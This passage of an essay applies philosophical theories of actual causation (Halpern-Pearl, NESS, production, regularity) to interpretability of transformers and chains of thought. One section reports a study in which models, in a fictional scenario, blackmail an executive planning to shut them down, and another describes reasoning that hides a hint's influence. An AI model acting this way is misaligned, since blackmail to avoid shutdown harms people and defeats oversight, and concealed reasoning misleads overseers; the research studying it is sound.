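The versions differ over the second condition. In 2015, Halpern required w to consist of the actual values of the variables in W. His reason is that people who blame Suzy for the broken bottle point to what happened, namely that her rock hit and Billy's didn't. If we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact. Holding variables at their actual values never makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock still hits the bottle.

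The 2001 and 2005 versions let w be any values, so they need a safeguard. When we return X to its actual value and keep W at w, the outcome must occur again. It must also still occur if we restore any of the remaining variables to their actual values.

The signal B in the preemption network shows why the safeguard is needed. B = 1 only made Q ready to act. If we set P to 0, however, the answer depends on B. With B = 1, Q writes 3 and the answer is "Mary", and with B = 0, Q writes 0 and the answer is "John". Without the safeguard, B would count as a cause of the actual answer, even though Q contributed nothing to it. With the safeguard, we keep P at 0 and B at 1 but restore Q to its actual value of 0. The sum is then 0 and the answer is "John", so B is not a cause. *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* (Fischer 2021) makes the same point about the assassins, using a variable for the supervisor's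 readiness to shoot.

The 2005 revision tightened the safeguard in response to another example. One man loads a second man's gun, but the second man doesn't shoot. A third man loads and fires his own gun, and a prisoner dies. Under the 2001 version, the first man's loading is a cause of the death, because the death depends on it if we suppose that the second man fired and the third did not. The 2005 version requires that, with X at its actual value, the outcome still occur when only some of the variables in W take their new values. If the third man doesn't fire and the second man behaves as he actually did, the prisoner lives, so loading the unused gun is not a cause. The 2015 version needs no safeguard because every variable in W already has its actual value, so restoring X recreates the original run.

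One definition by the philosopher Ned Hall requires every variable between the cause and the outcome to keep its actual value under the contingency. Halpern rejects this requirement with a case that resembles a transformer. Two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote, and a machine counts the votes. If one of them had voted no, the count would have been 1 instead of 2, so by Hall's test neither vote caused the measure to pass. The residual stream is a similar counter. In the overdetermination network, silencing one head changes the stream's sum but not the answer. Halpern and Pearl allow the sum to change as long as the answer stays the same.

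### Verdicts on the three small networks

The variables are the heads' outputs and the answer. Suppose for now that the only alternative to a head's actual output is 0, except that Q may write anything from 0 to 3.

In the preemption network, removing P while holding Q at 0 changes the answer, so P = 3 is a cause in every version of the definition. Q = 0 is not a cause, because any other value of Q only adds to the sum and so can't produce "John". Removing P and Q together does produce "John", but minimality rules out the pair because P = 3 already meets the definition's other conditions on its own.

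This comparison defines P's direct effect, and Halpern justifies holding Q at 0 on the grounds that Q actually wrote 0. Halpern and Pearl allow a contingency to break a mechanism, in this case the one that makes Q respond to P. The test therefore shows what P contributed while Q wrote 0, rather than predicting what would happen if P failed. It is also more flexible than measuring the direct effect, because we can hold any subset of the later components fixed and let the ones through which a head affects the output vary.

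In the overdetermination network, the answer doesn't depend on either head when the other is held at its actual value. So under the 2015 version, neither head is a cause by itself, but the two together are a joint cause. Under the earlier versions, we can first set one head to 0. The answer then depends on the other head, so each head is a cause.

The vote works the same way on a larger scale. With five heads set to 0, each remaining head is decisive, so all eleven heads are causes under the earlier versions. Under the 2015 version, each of the 462 groups of six heads is a joint cause.

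| Network | But-for test | 2001 and 2005 versions | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | No head | P | P |
| Overdetermination | No head | Each head | The two heads jointly |
| Vote | No head | Each of the eleven heads | Each of the 462 sets of six |

### Parts of causes

In the overdetermination and vote networks, no single head is a whole cause under the 2015 version, just as none passes the but-for test. Halpern therefore calls each member of a joint cause "part of a cause", and suggests that this is often what people ordinarily mean by "cause". Each voting head is part of 252 of the 462 joint causes. The term is unnecessary in the 2001 version, because its causes always turn out to be single variables.

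Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier ones. In the overdetermination and vote networks the converse also holds, so all the versions pick out the same heads and differ only in whether they label each one a cause or part of a cause. The 2015 labels also distinguish some cases that the earlier versions treat alike. Suppose that lightning strikes a forest while an arsonist drops a match. Under the earlier versions, each is a cause of the fire whether the fire needed both or only one. Under the 2015 version, each is a cause if the fire needed both, and they are a joint cause if either was enough. This corresponds to the difference between AND gates and OR gates that Chen and colleagues looked for in GPT-2 small.

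Neither vocabulary expresses how much a voting head contributed, for which Halpern turns to degrees of responsibility.

When the contributions are unequal, the versions can also disagree about whether something is part of a cause at all. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, the companies are a joint cause under the 2015 version and separate causes under the earlier versions. If it takes 80, A is a cause under the 2015 version and B isn't even part of one. Under the earlier versions, B is a cause if A could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, but not if A's only alternative was to dump nothing.

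Two heads that write 5 and 3 against a threshold of 4 have the same structure. Under the 2015 version, the head that writes 3 is not part of any cause of "Mary", although it supplied three-eighths of the total. This seems to me the version's least comfortable verdict for anyone who wants to know what a network's components did, since a head can work exactly as usual and lose its causal status because another head wrote more.

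The 2001 and 2005 versions err in the other direction. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. If they are the only candidates, B's voters are not causes of A's victory. But if there is a third candidate, C, who gets no votes, these versions count B's voters as causes. If eight of A's voters had chosen C, A would have led C by 9 to 8, and one of B's voters could then have forced a tie by switching to C. A language model always has other candidates because its vocabulary contains thousands of tokens. If heads can switch their support among tokens as voters can, a head that supported "John" could count as a cause of the output "Mary". The 2015 version avoids this because eight of A's voters could defeat A by switching to B, and no minimal set of voters whose switching would stop A from winning includes any of B's voters.

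### Disagreement in law and philosophy

Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, report that after long study in law, philosophy and computer science, scholars still disagree about the right verdicts in cases of overdetermination. Their example is a firing squad in which several soldiers fire together so that nobody can identify who fired the fatal shot. If no soldier individually caused the death, the arrangement dilutes responsibility as well as hiding it.

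According to Halpern, company B should typically count as a contributing cause in law when 80 kilograms were enough to kill the fish. But Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that one legal standard, the NESS test, excludes such contributors. Under that test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. The NESS test and the 2015 version do not count Jane as a cause, while the 2001 and 2005 versions do.

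Dyrkolbotn favors counting Jane as a cause, along with anything else that contributed. Many people would hesitate to call her a cause if she had given 1% of a lethal dose, and few would deny it if she had given 99%, but there is no obvious place to draw the line.

Fischer rejects the treatment of overdetermining causes as one joint cause, and also rejects the assumption that there is a single correct concept of actual causation. Fischer distinguishes three concepts by what it would take to prevent the effect:

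- For a total cause, which passes the but-for test, changing the cause is enough.
- For a path-changing cause, such as the trainee's shot, we must also stop the backup from responding.
- For a contributing cause, such as one of two simultaneous lethal shots, we must intervene separately on the other contributors.

P is a path-changing cause of "Mary", and the heads in the other two networks are contributing causes. These labels help a researcher who wants to stop a model from giving an answer, because each one indicates which interventions would work. They don't settle which heads should be called causes without qualification, but they make that question less pressing.

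Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, still want a single definition. They note that the 2015 version handles overdetermination only through joint causes. They propose a definition that again allows variables to be held fixed at non-actual values, so that each of two sufficient fires is a cause by itself. They also object that the Halpern–Pearl versions count switches as causes.

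### What the modeller has to choose

All these verdicts depend on which variables the model includes. If we leave Q out of the preemption network and write the answer as a function of P and B, we can no longer hold the silent backup fixed. Under the 2015 version, P is then no longer a cause but only part of a joint cause with B, the signal that merely made Q ready.

Adding variables can have the opposite effect. Halpern adds three variables to the forest fire example, for lightning alone, a match alone, and both together. The first two are 0 in the actual case, and holding them at 0 makes the fire depend on the lightning and on the match separately, so each becomes a cause rather than part of one. Halpern considers this a feature, since someone who includes such variables evidently cares how the fire came about. In a neural network, a variable should also correspond to something the network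 computes. If a later neuron responds only when one head is active without the other, there is a reason to include a variable for that condition, but otherwise the variable only relabels the heads.

The causes identified depend just as much on the alternative values allowed. If patching makes each head in the overdetermination network write −3, each head is a but-for cause, and there is no longer a joint cause. If heads in the vote can write −1, changing three of them is enough to change the output, and the number of joint causes falls from 462 to 165. If Q could write less than −1, its inactivity would be a but-for cause of "Mary".

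The alternatives allowed for one head can affect whether another head is part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn shows this with the poison example. Under the 2015 version, Jane is not part of a cause if Julie could have given nothing, but Jane is if Julie's only alternative was half a dose. The choice between zero and mean ablation can have the same effect. Suppose one head writes 1, another writes 2, and the threshold is 2. Setting the larger head to 0 gives "John", so it is the only cause. But if the larger head's average output is 1, mean ablation of that head leaves a sum of 2 and the answer "Mary", and only replacing both heads' outputs gives "John". The smaller head is now part of a cause, although its output and its replacement (0) are the same as before.

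The remaining choice is how to define the outcome. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, define it as a set of acceptable outputs, which may be all values above a threshold or an interval around the actual output. If the outcome in the vote is that the margin stays within 1 of its actual value, any two heads are enough to change it, so each of the 55 pairs of heads is a joint cause.

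Strobel and colleagues apply the 2015 version to input features that influence one another. In their main example, a network rates a loan applicant as high risk. The applicant's high income leads to high expenses, so changing income to low also lowers expenses unless the contingency holds expenses fixed. Their algorithm searches for every minimal cause, and in their experiments 68.7% of predictions had more than one. In a case study of the US food assistance programme SNAP, treating the features as independent more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to their causal model. That model is an assumption, because someone has to supply the equations between income and expenses from knowledge of the world, whereas a network's computation graph supplies the equations between its heads.

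## Holding parts of a transformer fixed to expose a masked cause

Several common techniques for studying transformers already hold parts of the network fixed, as Halpern and Pearl's test requires. Researchers usually hold these parts fixed for reasons unrelated to actual causation, and the techniques differ in which parts they fix.

### What the common techniques hold fixed

When Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the name mover heads, they held every head except the one they were testing at its original output. In Halpern and Pearl's terms, the contingency set W contains all the other heads. This prevents later backup heads from responding to the change, but later MLPs can still respond.

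Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used a narrower path to study how the model completes the year in which a war ended. They measured the direct effect of the layer 10 MLP by replacing its contribution to the logits with what it would contribute if the prompt gave 1701 as the war's first year. The heads and MLP of layer 11 still received the layer 10 MLP's original output, so W contains every later component.

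Freezing also distinguishes two arrangements that, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, look identical in ordinary patching. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B receives A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Freezing B removes A's effect in the first arrangement but not in the second.

Freezing part of a transformer can hide a cause as well as expose one. The S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend, so freezing the name movers removes that effect. Wang and colleagues found the four S-inhibition heads by patching the path from each head to the name movers' queries (the signals that determine where they attend) and letting the later heads recompute.

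In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build an attribution graph, which shows the steps that led to one output on one prompt. They replace the model's MLPs with a trained substitute made of features, units that often respond to a recognisable concept and of which few are active at once. They then freeze the attention patterns and the numbers by which the normalization steps divide the residual stream, keeping both at their values on that prompt. The input to each feature becomes a plain sum, so each active earlier feature has a definite share in it.

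Freezing the normalization is fairly harmless at the end of the network. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number changes the margin but not which token comes first, unless the model also adds a constant bias, which can change the order. Freezing can matter more in earlier layers, because the rescaled stream then passes through further nonlinear components.

Freezing attention can hide why a model attended to a particular token, which may be the most interesting part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". Their graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The reason is presumably that "Aunt" came before it. The second "Aunt" affects the answer by directing attention, which the graph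 holds fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an account of the attention patterns to the graphs.

| Technique | Held at its value on this prompt | Free to respond | Causes it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching from a head to the logits | All other heads | MLPs | Heads that act through other heads |
| Path patching from the layer 10 MLP to the logits | Every later component | Only the final step to the logits | Anything that acts through a later component |
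| Attribution graph | Attention patterns and normalization | Later features | Anything that acts by redirecting attention |

An attribution graph also describes the substitute rather than the model. Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make the two agree exactly on the original prompt, but they can respond differently when something changes. One layer after a change, their responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), and the differences grew in later layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by altering features in the original model, again with the attention patterns frozen.

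### Testing one head on one prompt

Each of these techniques fixes W in advance, whereas Halpern's 2015 definition requires only that some W exist. A test for one head on one prompt therefore has to try different sets. For head P in the preemption network, it goes as follows:

1. **Choose the outcome and the alternative value.** The outcome is the word "Mary". The alternative for P is 0, its output on a prompt with three unrelated names.
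2. **Run the prompt and record every activation.** P writes 3, the signal B is 1, Q writes 0, and the sum of 3 exceeds the threshold of 2.
3. **Change the head and let everything respond.** Q rises to 3, the sum stays at 3, and the answer is still "Mary". If the answer had changed, P would be a but-for cause and we could stop.
4. **Change the head again with some later components frozen.** With Q frozen at 0, the sum is 0 and the answer is "John". P = 3 therefore passes.
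5. **If the answer hasn't changed, freeze a different set.** If no set works, test the head together with other heads.
6. **Check minimality.** A single head passes automatically, because freezing components without changing anything just reproduces the original run. The pair P and Q would fail, because P passes alone.

The same steps again rule out Q. They also rule out B, because whatever we freeze, setting B to 0 leaves Q at 0 while P is writing 3.

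Only components that come after the head are worth freezing, because the others keep their recorded values anyway. For head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, that leaves 24 heads and 3 MLPs, so there are about 134 million possible sets to freeze. Two of these are quick to test and already standard: the empty set, which gives the head's total effect, and the full set, which gives its direct effect. If either effect changes the answer, the head is a cause.

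A head may still be a cause even if neither of the standard measurements reveals it. Suppose P writes nothing to the output itself. Head R copies P's 3 into the output, and Q again writes 3 minus P's value. If we remove P and freeze nothing, Q writes 3 instead of R, and the answer stays "Mary". If we remove P and freeze both R and Q, R keeps writing 3 and the answer also stays "Mary". The answer becomes "John" only if we remove P, freeze Q and let R respond. An S-inhibition head could be in this position, since it works through name movers that have backups.

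I don't know of any tool that carries out the whole procedure for heads in a language model. *Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, a page in a public framework for validating claims about circuits, lists the test, but its script was still a placeholder in May 2026, and no implementation seems to have appeared since. The proposed search would start with all other components ablated and restore them until the answer depends on the candidate. This search is closer to the 2005 definition, because ablated components don't have their actual values. But the page's definition omits the 2005 safeguard, so it would count B as a cause in the preemption network.

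*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a working method that comes close to this. ACC++ searches for the signals that made a head attend to a particular token on a single prompt. It removes contributions from the head's input, starting with those it estimates to be the most important, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The remaining contributions keep their actual values. This is a but-for test on a group of signals, with the head's attention rather than the model's answer as the outcome. The search is greedy, so a smaller group might have been enough.

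### Combinations that the model never produces

When we freeze components at their actual values, the network did compute each of those values on this prompt, but it may be unable to produce them together with the changed one. In the preemption network, the combination P = 0, B = 1 and Q = 0 never occurs, because Q writes 3 whenever B is 1 and P is 0. We might worry that the test shows only how the network behaves in an impossible state, rather than how it normally works.

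Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily such states arise. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural, but taking one coordinate from each can give (r, r), which lies outside the circle, r√2 from the origin. They prove that exhaustive mixing produces unnatural points for most shapes, except a box aligned with the axes, where the value of one coordinate puts no limit on the others. A backup creates such a limit. While B = 1, the preemption network's outputs always satisfy P + Q = 3 for P between 0 and 3, so freezing Q while P changes moves them off that line.

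An unnatural state can also produce a misleading result. In one example from Grant and colleagues, three units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. The third unit is inactive on every natural input. They add the average difference between the two classes to a class-B activation, and the score rises from 0 to 0.5, as expected if that difference encoded the class. But the whole increase comes from the third unit, so the apparent confirmation depends on a pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs.

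They suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of class-A activations, which removes the effect. In this example, however, the nearest mixture lies halfway between the only two natural class-A activations, and the network gives it a score of 0, so it doesn't classify that point as A either. An average of real activations can be as unnatural as any other combination, so mean ablation also calls for caution.

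The objection doesn't apply equally to every frozen set. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the later computation. The output of the preemption network depends only on the sum of P and Q, and P = 0 with Q = 0 is an ordinary state on the prompt with three unrelated names, where B is also 0. So only Q's failure to change is impossible, and everything after Q receives a familiar input. In a real model, a researcher could look for a natural prompt that produces the same combination.

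Freezing every later component also gives substantial protection, because no dormant neuron or head can switch on when only the final normalization and the output matrix read the altered stream. The risk is greater when later MLPs can respond, as in Wang and colleagues' path patching, and greater still with the intermediate sets needed for heads that act through other heads. I think the objection is weak for a head that writes straight to the output, but a changed answer needs further checking if the head acts through others.

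One precaution is to choose the alternative value carefully. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) compares ways of finding the heads through which a number in the prompt affects GPT-2 small's output. Corrupting the input to heads 5.6 and 6.1 made the model less likely to output any number at all, but replacing it with the input from a prompt with a different number had no effect. The corrupted input might not represent a number, so it can disrupt the model's more basic prediction that a number comes next.

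Another precaution is to check automatically for unnatural activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, records the normal range of each component's activations and flags patched values far outside it. It labels a flagged value "pernicious" if the patch was at least a tenth the size of the effect under study. This check would miss the problem in the preemption network, because 0 is an ordinary value for P and for Q, and only the combination is abnormal. Detecting that requires a record of which values occur together.

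Examples from trained models are harder to interpret. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in colliders. Five heads in its circuit depend on or accompany a main source head. Four had negative direct effects, from −1.13 to −2.95, compared with +4.25 for the source. The paper attributes this to the mismatch created by transplanting one head's output without the signal from the source. That is plausible, but the four heads might also lower the correct answer's score, as two heads in the IOI circuit do.

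Grant and colleagues also warn that an intervention can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. This is a problem for general claims about what a component does. It matters less for a claim about the cause of a single output, which concerns only one context.

### Average scores and single prompts

Averaging results over prompts, as Wang and colleagues did, reveals little about any one output, even when the frozen set is well chosen. A head with an average score of 0.5 may be moderately important on every prompt, or decisive on half of them and irrelevant on the rest. *Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)* points out that in the second case, the main thing to explain is under what conditions the head becomes decisive.

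*Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (2025) reports a small instance in GPT-2. On the prompt "Lions are carnivores. Cows are", the model wrongly gave "omnivores" a logit 0.85 higher than "herbivores". Ablating a head that looked important across many prompts raised this gap to 0.88, while ablating one that looked unimportant raised it to 1.72. This is a single prompt, and the overall rankings of heads came from correlations rather than ablations. Neither head was a but-for cause of the error, since "omnivores" still had the higher logit after each ablation.

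Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They mixed two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting circuit reproduced 92% of the model's margin on addition and 70% on the boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored 92% on addition but −17% on the boxes, so the tasks used different mechanisms, which good average performance had concealed.

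The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing features such as the wording or the number of names, then tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. The circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. On the box task in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object reproduced 93% of the margin on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. They suggest sorting prompts by their individual scores before averaging, which gives better groups, though the result still describes a group of prompts.

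Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, also argue that a circuit for a whole dataset doesn't explain the answer to one query, and they search for a separate circuit for each query. Franco and colleagues did this for IOI prompts and found that GPT-2 small's circuits fall into two clusters, according to which name comes first. Head 9.9 copies the answer in both clusters but responds to different signals. When the correct name comes second, it responds to a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, as in the sentence about Mary and John, it relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these labels, so they are only suggestive. But the signals differ regardless of their labels, and an average over both orders would blend two sets of upstream causes.

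### Deleted sentences that come back

The same problems arise in the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Every new word depends on all the text so far, so each sentence can be a cause of the answer, and later sentences can act as backups for earlier ones.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that in the vast majority of cases, deleting one sentence of a model's reasoning, or overwriting it in any of three ways, made no meaningful difference to whether the model reached the correct answer when the rest of the text was left unchanged. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the other steps contain enough to recover the answer.

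*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses such deletions to score every sentence's effect on every later one. Its method, AttriCoT, removes a sentence, holds the later text fixed as the model wrote it, and measures how much less probable that text becomes. This applies the frozen contingency to sentences, and it takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything new. But if sentence 3 works out a total and sentence 8 repeats it, deleting sentence 3 will hardly affect the final answer, because sentence 8 is still there. The scores can show that sentence 3 influenced sentence 8, so we have to trace its effect on the answer through sentence 8. If two sentences independently supply the same fact, deleting either one may change almost nothing. A variant that also deletes random pairs of sentences provides some evidence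 about such cases, but it still fits a model that adds up the sentences' separate effects.

The alternative is to let the model rewrite what follows. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupt one reasoning step, delete the text after it, and have the model continue. Across three models, the corrupted step constrained the continuation more on tasks that were harder for the model. Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the model ignores its reasoning. But the result would be the same if the model normally relied on the step and recomputed the correct value when the step was corrupted. Similarly, removing P from the preemption network doesn't change the output, but it would be wrong to conclude that P didn't cause it.

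To separate these possibilities, we have to keep the deleted content from returning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches*, using a fictional scenario where an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations from the point just before it. If similar content reappeared later, they resampled from there. They defined a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts needed to eliminate its content. They then compared the model's final actions when the content was present with its actions when the content was absent from the whole continuation.

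Without this precaution, all types of sentence looked about equally important. With it, sentences that formed a plan stood out, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect and disappeared after about one to four attempts. The result for plans is partly built into the test, since a model that never considers threatening the executive is unlikely to do so. The self-preservation result is more informative, though Macar and colleagues note that a motive could operate inside the model without appearing in the text.

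Resampling also uses new random draws for each continuation, so the comparison shows only how much a sentence changed the probability of blackmail from that point on. To find out whether the sentence caused this particular act of blackmail, we would have to keep the original draws.

Unnatural interventions are also a problem here, but they seem to hide causes rather than invent them. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into models' chains of thought. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other chains of thought barely changed the rate of blackmail, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

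In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and had the model answer each question again with the opening sentences of the original chain held fixed. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, so at least part of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

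## The production view: causes as parts of what brought the output about

Halpern and Pearl identify P's contribution by asking what would have happened without P if Q had still been inactive. The rival production view starts from what actually happened. P wrote 3, the sum passed the threshold, and the model output "Mary". On this view, that is enough to make P a cause, regardless of what Q would have done without P.

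### Dependence and production

Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, argues that the word "cause" covers two relations. Dependence is what the but-for test detects, while one event produces another if it helps to bring it about. Hall attaches three principles to production:

- **Transitivity.** If C produces D and D produces E, then C produces E.
- **Locality.** A continuous chain of intermediate events connects a producer to its effect.
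- **Intrinsicness.** Whether a process produces an outcome depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on what else is going on nearby.

Preemption is production without dependence. (Dependence without production occurs in double prevention, which is the main objection to treating production as the whole of causation.)

Hall's blueprint strategy uses intrinsicness to identify causes. We find a case in which the same process runs without a backup, test whether removing the candidate cause changes the outcome, and apply the result to the original case. For Suzy, we imagine the same throw with Billy absent. For head P, we take a prompt on which P writes 3 but the signal B is 0. Q then writes 0 with or without P, so removing P lowers the sum from 3 to 0 and changes the answer to "John". P, Q and the sum have the same values in the run we want to explain, so by intrinsicness P is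 a cause there too.

Hall admits that two throws never match perfectly, if only because Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's. He doesn't settle how close the match must be. The two runs of the small network match exactly except for B. In a language model, a prompt that disabled the backup would usually change many other activations, so a researcher would have to decide which differences matter.

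### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

We can use intrinsicness to decide when to carry a verdict over, but it doesn't define production. In an influential account, the philosopher J. L. Mackie held that a typical cause is an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. A voting head is an example. Its 1 is insufficient alone, but together with five other heads it forms a set that guarantees "Mary". The head is a necessary part of that set because five heads are too few, and the set is unnecessary because another six heads would also do.

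The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, a necessary element of a sufficient set, is very similar. It also covers a factor that is sufficient by itself, such as P. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, states the test in structural equations. C = c is a direct cause of E = e if both are actual and there is a set of other actual facts, W = w, such that:

- C = c and W = w together guarantee E = e through E's own equation, whatever values the remaining variables take
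- W = w alone does not guarantee it

C = c is then a NESS cause of E = e if a chain of direct causes leads from one to the other.

Suppose heads cannot write less than 0. P = 3 then guarantees a sum of at least 2, so it is a NESS cause of "Mary". Q = 0 is not a cause, because P = 3 is sufficient without it and Q = 0 is not sufficient alone. Each head in the overdetermination network is a cause for the same reason as P, and each voting head is a cause because it is a necessary member of a sufficient set of six. Individual heads therefore count as causes under this test in cases where they are only parts of joint causes under Halpern's 2015 version.

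NESS also excludes some idle components that the 2005 version counts as causes. In an example from Beckers, E occurs if C and D are both on or if A is on, and A is on exactly when D is off. Suppose that C is on and D is off, so A brings about E. The 2005 version counts C as a cause because turning D on would turn A off and make E depend on C. NESS does not, because no set of actual facts needs C to be sufficient for E.

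P = 3 is sufficient by itself only if heads can't write less than 0. If Q could write −100, the smallest sufficient set would be P = 3 with Q = 0, and Q = 0 would also be a cause. In a transformer, if every component could write any value, only the complete set of components that write to the output would be sufficient. Each would then be a cause of "Mary", including the heads that pushed toward "John". To apply NESS, a researcher therefore has to limit each component to a range, such as the values it takes on ordinary prompts.

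Because NESS follows chains, as Lewis's theory does, it also counts the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival.

### Switches

A similar problem arises with switches. An engineer flips a switch, which sends a train down the left-hand track instead of the right-hand one. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives exactly as it would have otherwise. Let S be the switch, L and R the train's taking each track, and Y its arrival:

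- L = S
- R = 1 − S
- Y = 1 if L = 1 or R = 1, and otherwise 0

Most people deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival. But S = 1 guarantees L = 1, which guarantees Y = 1, so S = 1 is a NESS cause.

The switch is also a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition. If we hold R at its actual value of 0 and set S to 0, the train takes neither track and doesn't arrive. Halpern and Pearl defended this verdict in 2005. They conceded that the switch makes no difference if everything works as specified, but argued that by giving each track its own equation, we allow for a track failing. A transformer could contain a switch of this kind. If "Mary" appears twice in a prompt, one head might determine which occurrence a later head copies, although either would give the same answer.

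In *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, Beckers and Vennekens look for a definition between Hall's two concepts, treating dependence as sufficient for causation and production as necessary. To exclude switches, they add an asymmetry principle that C caused E only if the absence of C would not also have caused E. Flipping the switch and leaving it alone both lead to the arrival, so neither is a cause.

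They also record when each event happens, which rules out Billy's rock because it arrives after the bottle has shattered. Timing doesn't help at the output of a transformer, where the final matrix acts on all the contributions at once and none can arrive late.

The asymmetry principle also rules out P as a cause. If P = 0, Q writes 3, which guarantees "Mary", so P's absence would also have caused the answer. Beckers and Vennekens accept that early preemption has the same structure as a switch, and attribute our different judgements to how reliable we think the backup is. Billy might miss, whereas railway tracks seldom fail. Similarly, if someone catches a cricket ball that was heading for a brick wall with a window behind it, most people don't think the catch saved the window. When a backup might fail, Beckers and Vennekens leave open whether it would have succeeded, so Suzy's throw counts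 as a cause because Billy might have missed. But a researcher can remove P, run the network again, and confirm that Q writes exactly 3, so on this prompt Q is as reliable a backup as the wall.

Beckers later proposed the counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS. Under this definition, a variable's actual value is a cause if it leads to the outcome along some path and an alternative value does not lead to the outcome along that path or any part of it. P is a cause because it leads directly to "Mary", while its absence leads there only through Q. The boulder is not a cause, because its absence would secure the hiker's survival directly, and CNESS treats a direct route as part of every path. But the switch is a cause again, because its two positions lead to the outcome along different tracks.

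### Regularity accounts

The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Guenther have tried to define causation without asking what would have happened if the cause had been absent. In their 2022 account, they remove enough information about what happened that the outcome is no longer settled, then add the candidate cause and check whether the outcome follows. In the overdetermination network, we remove what both heads wrote. Adding back the fact that one head wrote 3 is enough to give "Mary", so that head is a cause.

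Andreas and Guenther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, also question the practice of holding other events fixed. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit the bottle, so it seems causally impossible to remove her throw and keep his miss. Anyone who allows this combination needs a reason to disallow a boulder that rolls toward the hiker without having come loose. Allowing that too would make the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival.

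Regularity and counterfactual theories differ less than they seem to. In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) examines seven definitions that Andreas and Guenther have published. He proves that the latest, which they present as a new kind of theory, is equivalent both to one of their regularity definitions and to a counterfactual definition. The second proof relies on simple logic. If the facts and equations we keep would yield the outcome whether we added C or not-C, they already yield it on their own. So when adding C yields the outcome, saying that the outcome was still open is equivalent to saying that adding not-C would not have yielded it. Since these definitions agree on every case, we can't use examples to choose between them.

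In the preemption case, they count P as a cause only if the model includes B. With B included, we can forget the values of P and B but keep the fact that Q wrote 0. Q might have written 0 because B was off, so P's value is still open, and adding P = 3 gives "Mary". If the model omits B, Q writing 0 already implies that P was active, so we can't keep that fact while leaving P's value open.

Even when the model includes B, their recent definitions let us disregard B = 1 only if it is "deviant", which usually means that something happened or that someone broke a norm. Beckers objects with a story that has the same structure as the trainee assassin's case, in which a trainee surgeon saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate. A supervising surgeon ought to be ready, so on these definitions the trainee did not cause the patient's survival. A network has no moral norms, and if "deviant"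 meant statistically unusual, whether P counts as a cause on one prompt would depend on how often B is on across other prompts.

### Lee and Bareinboim's definition

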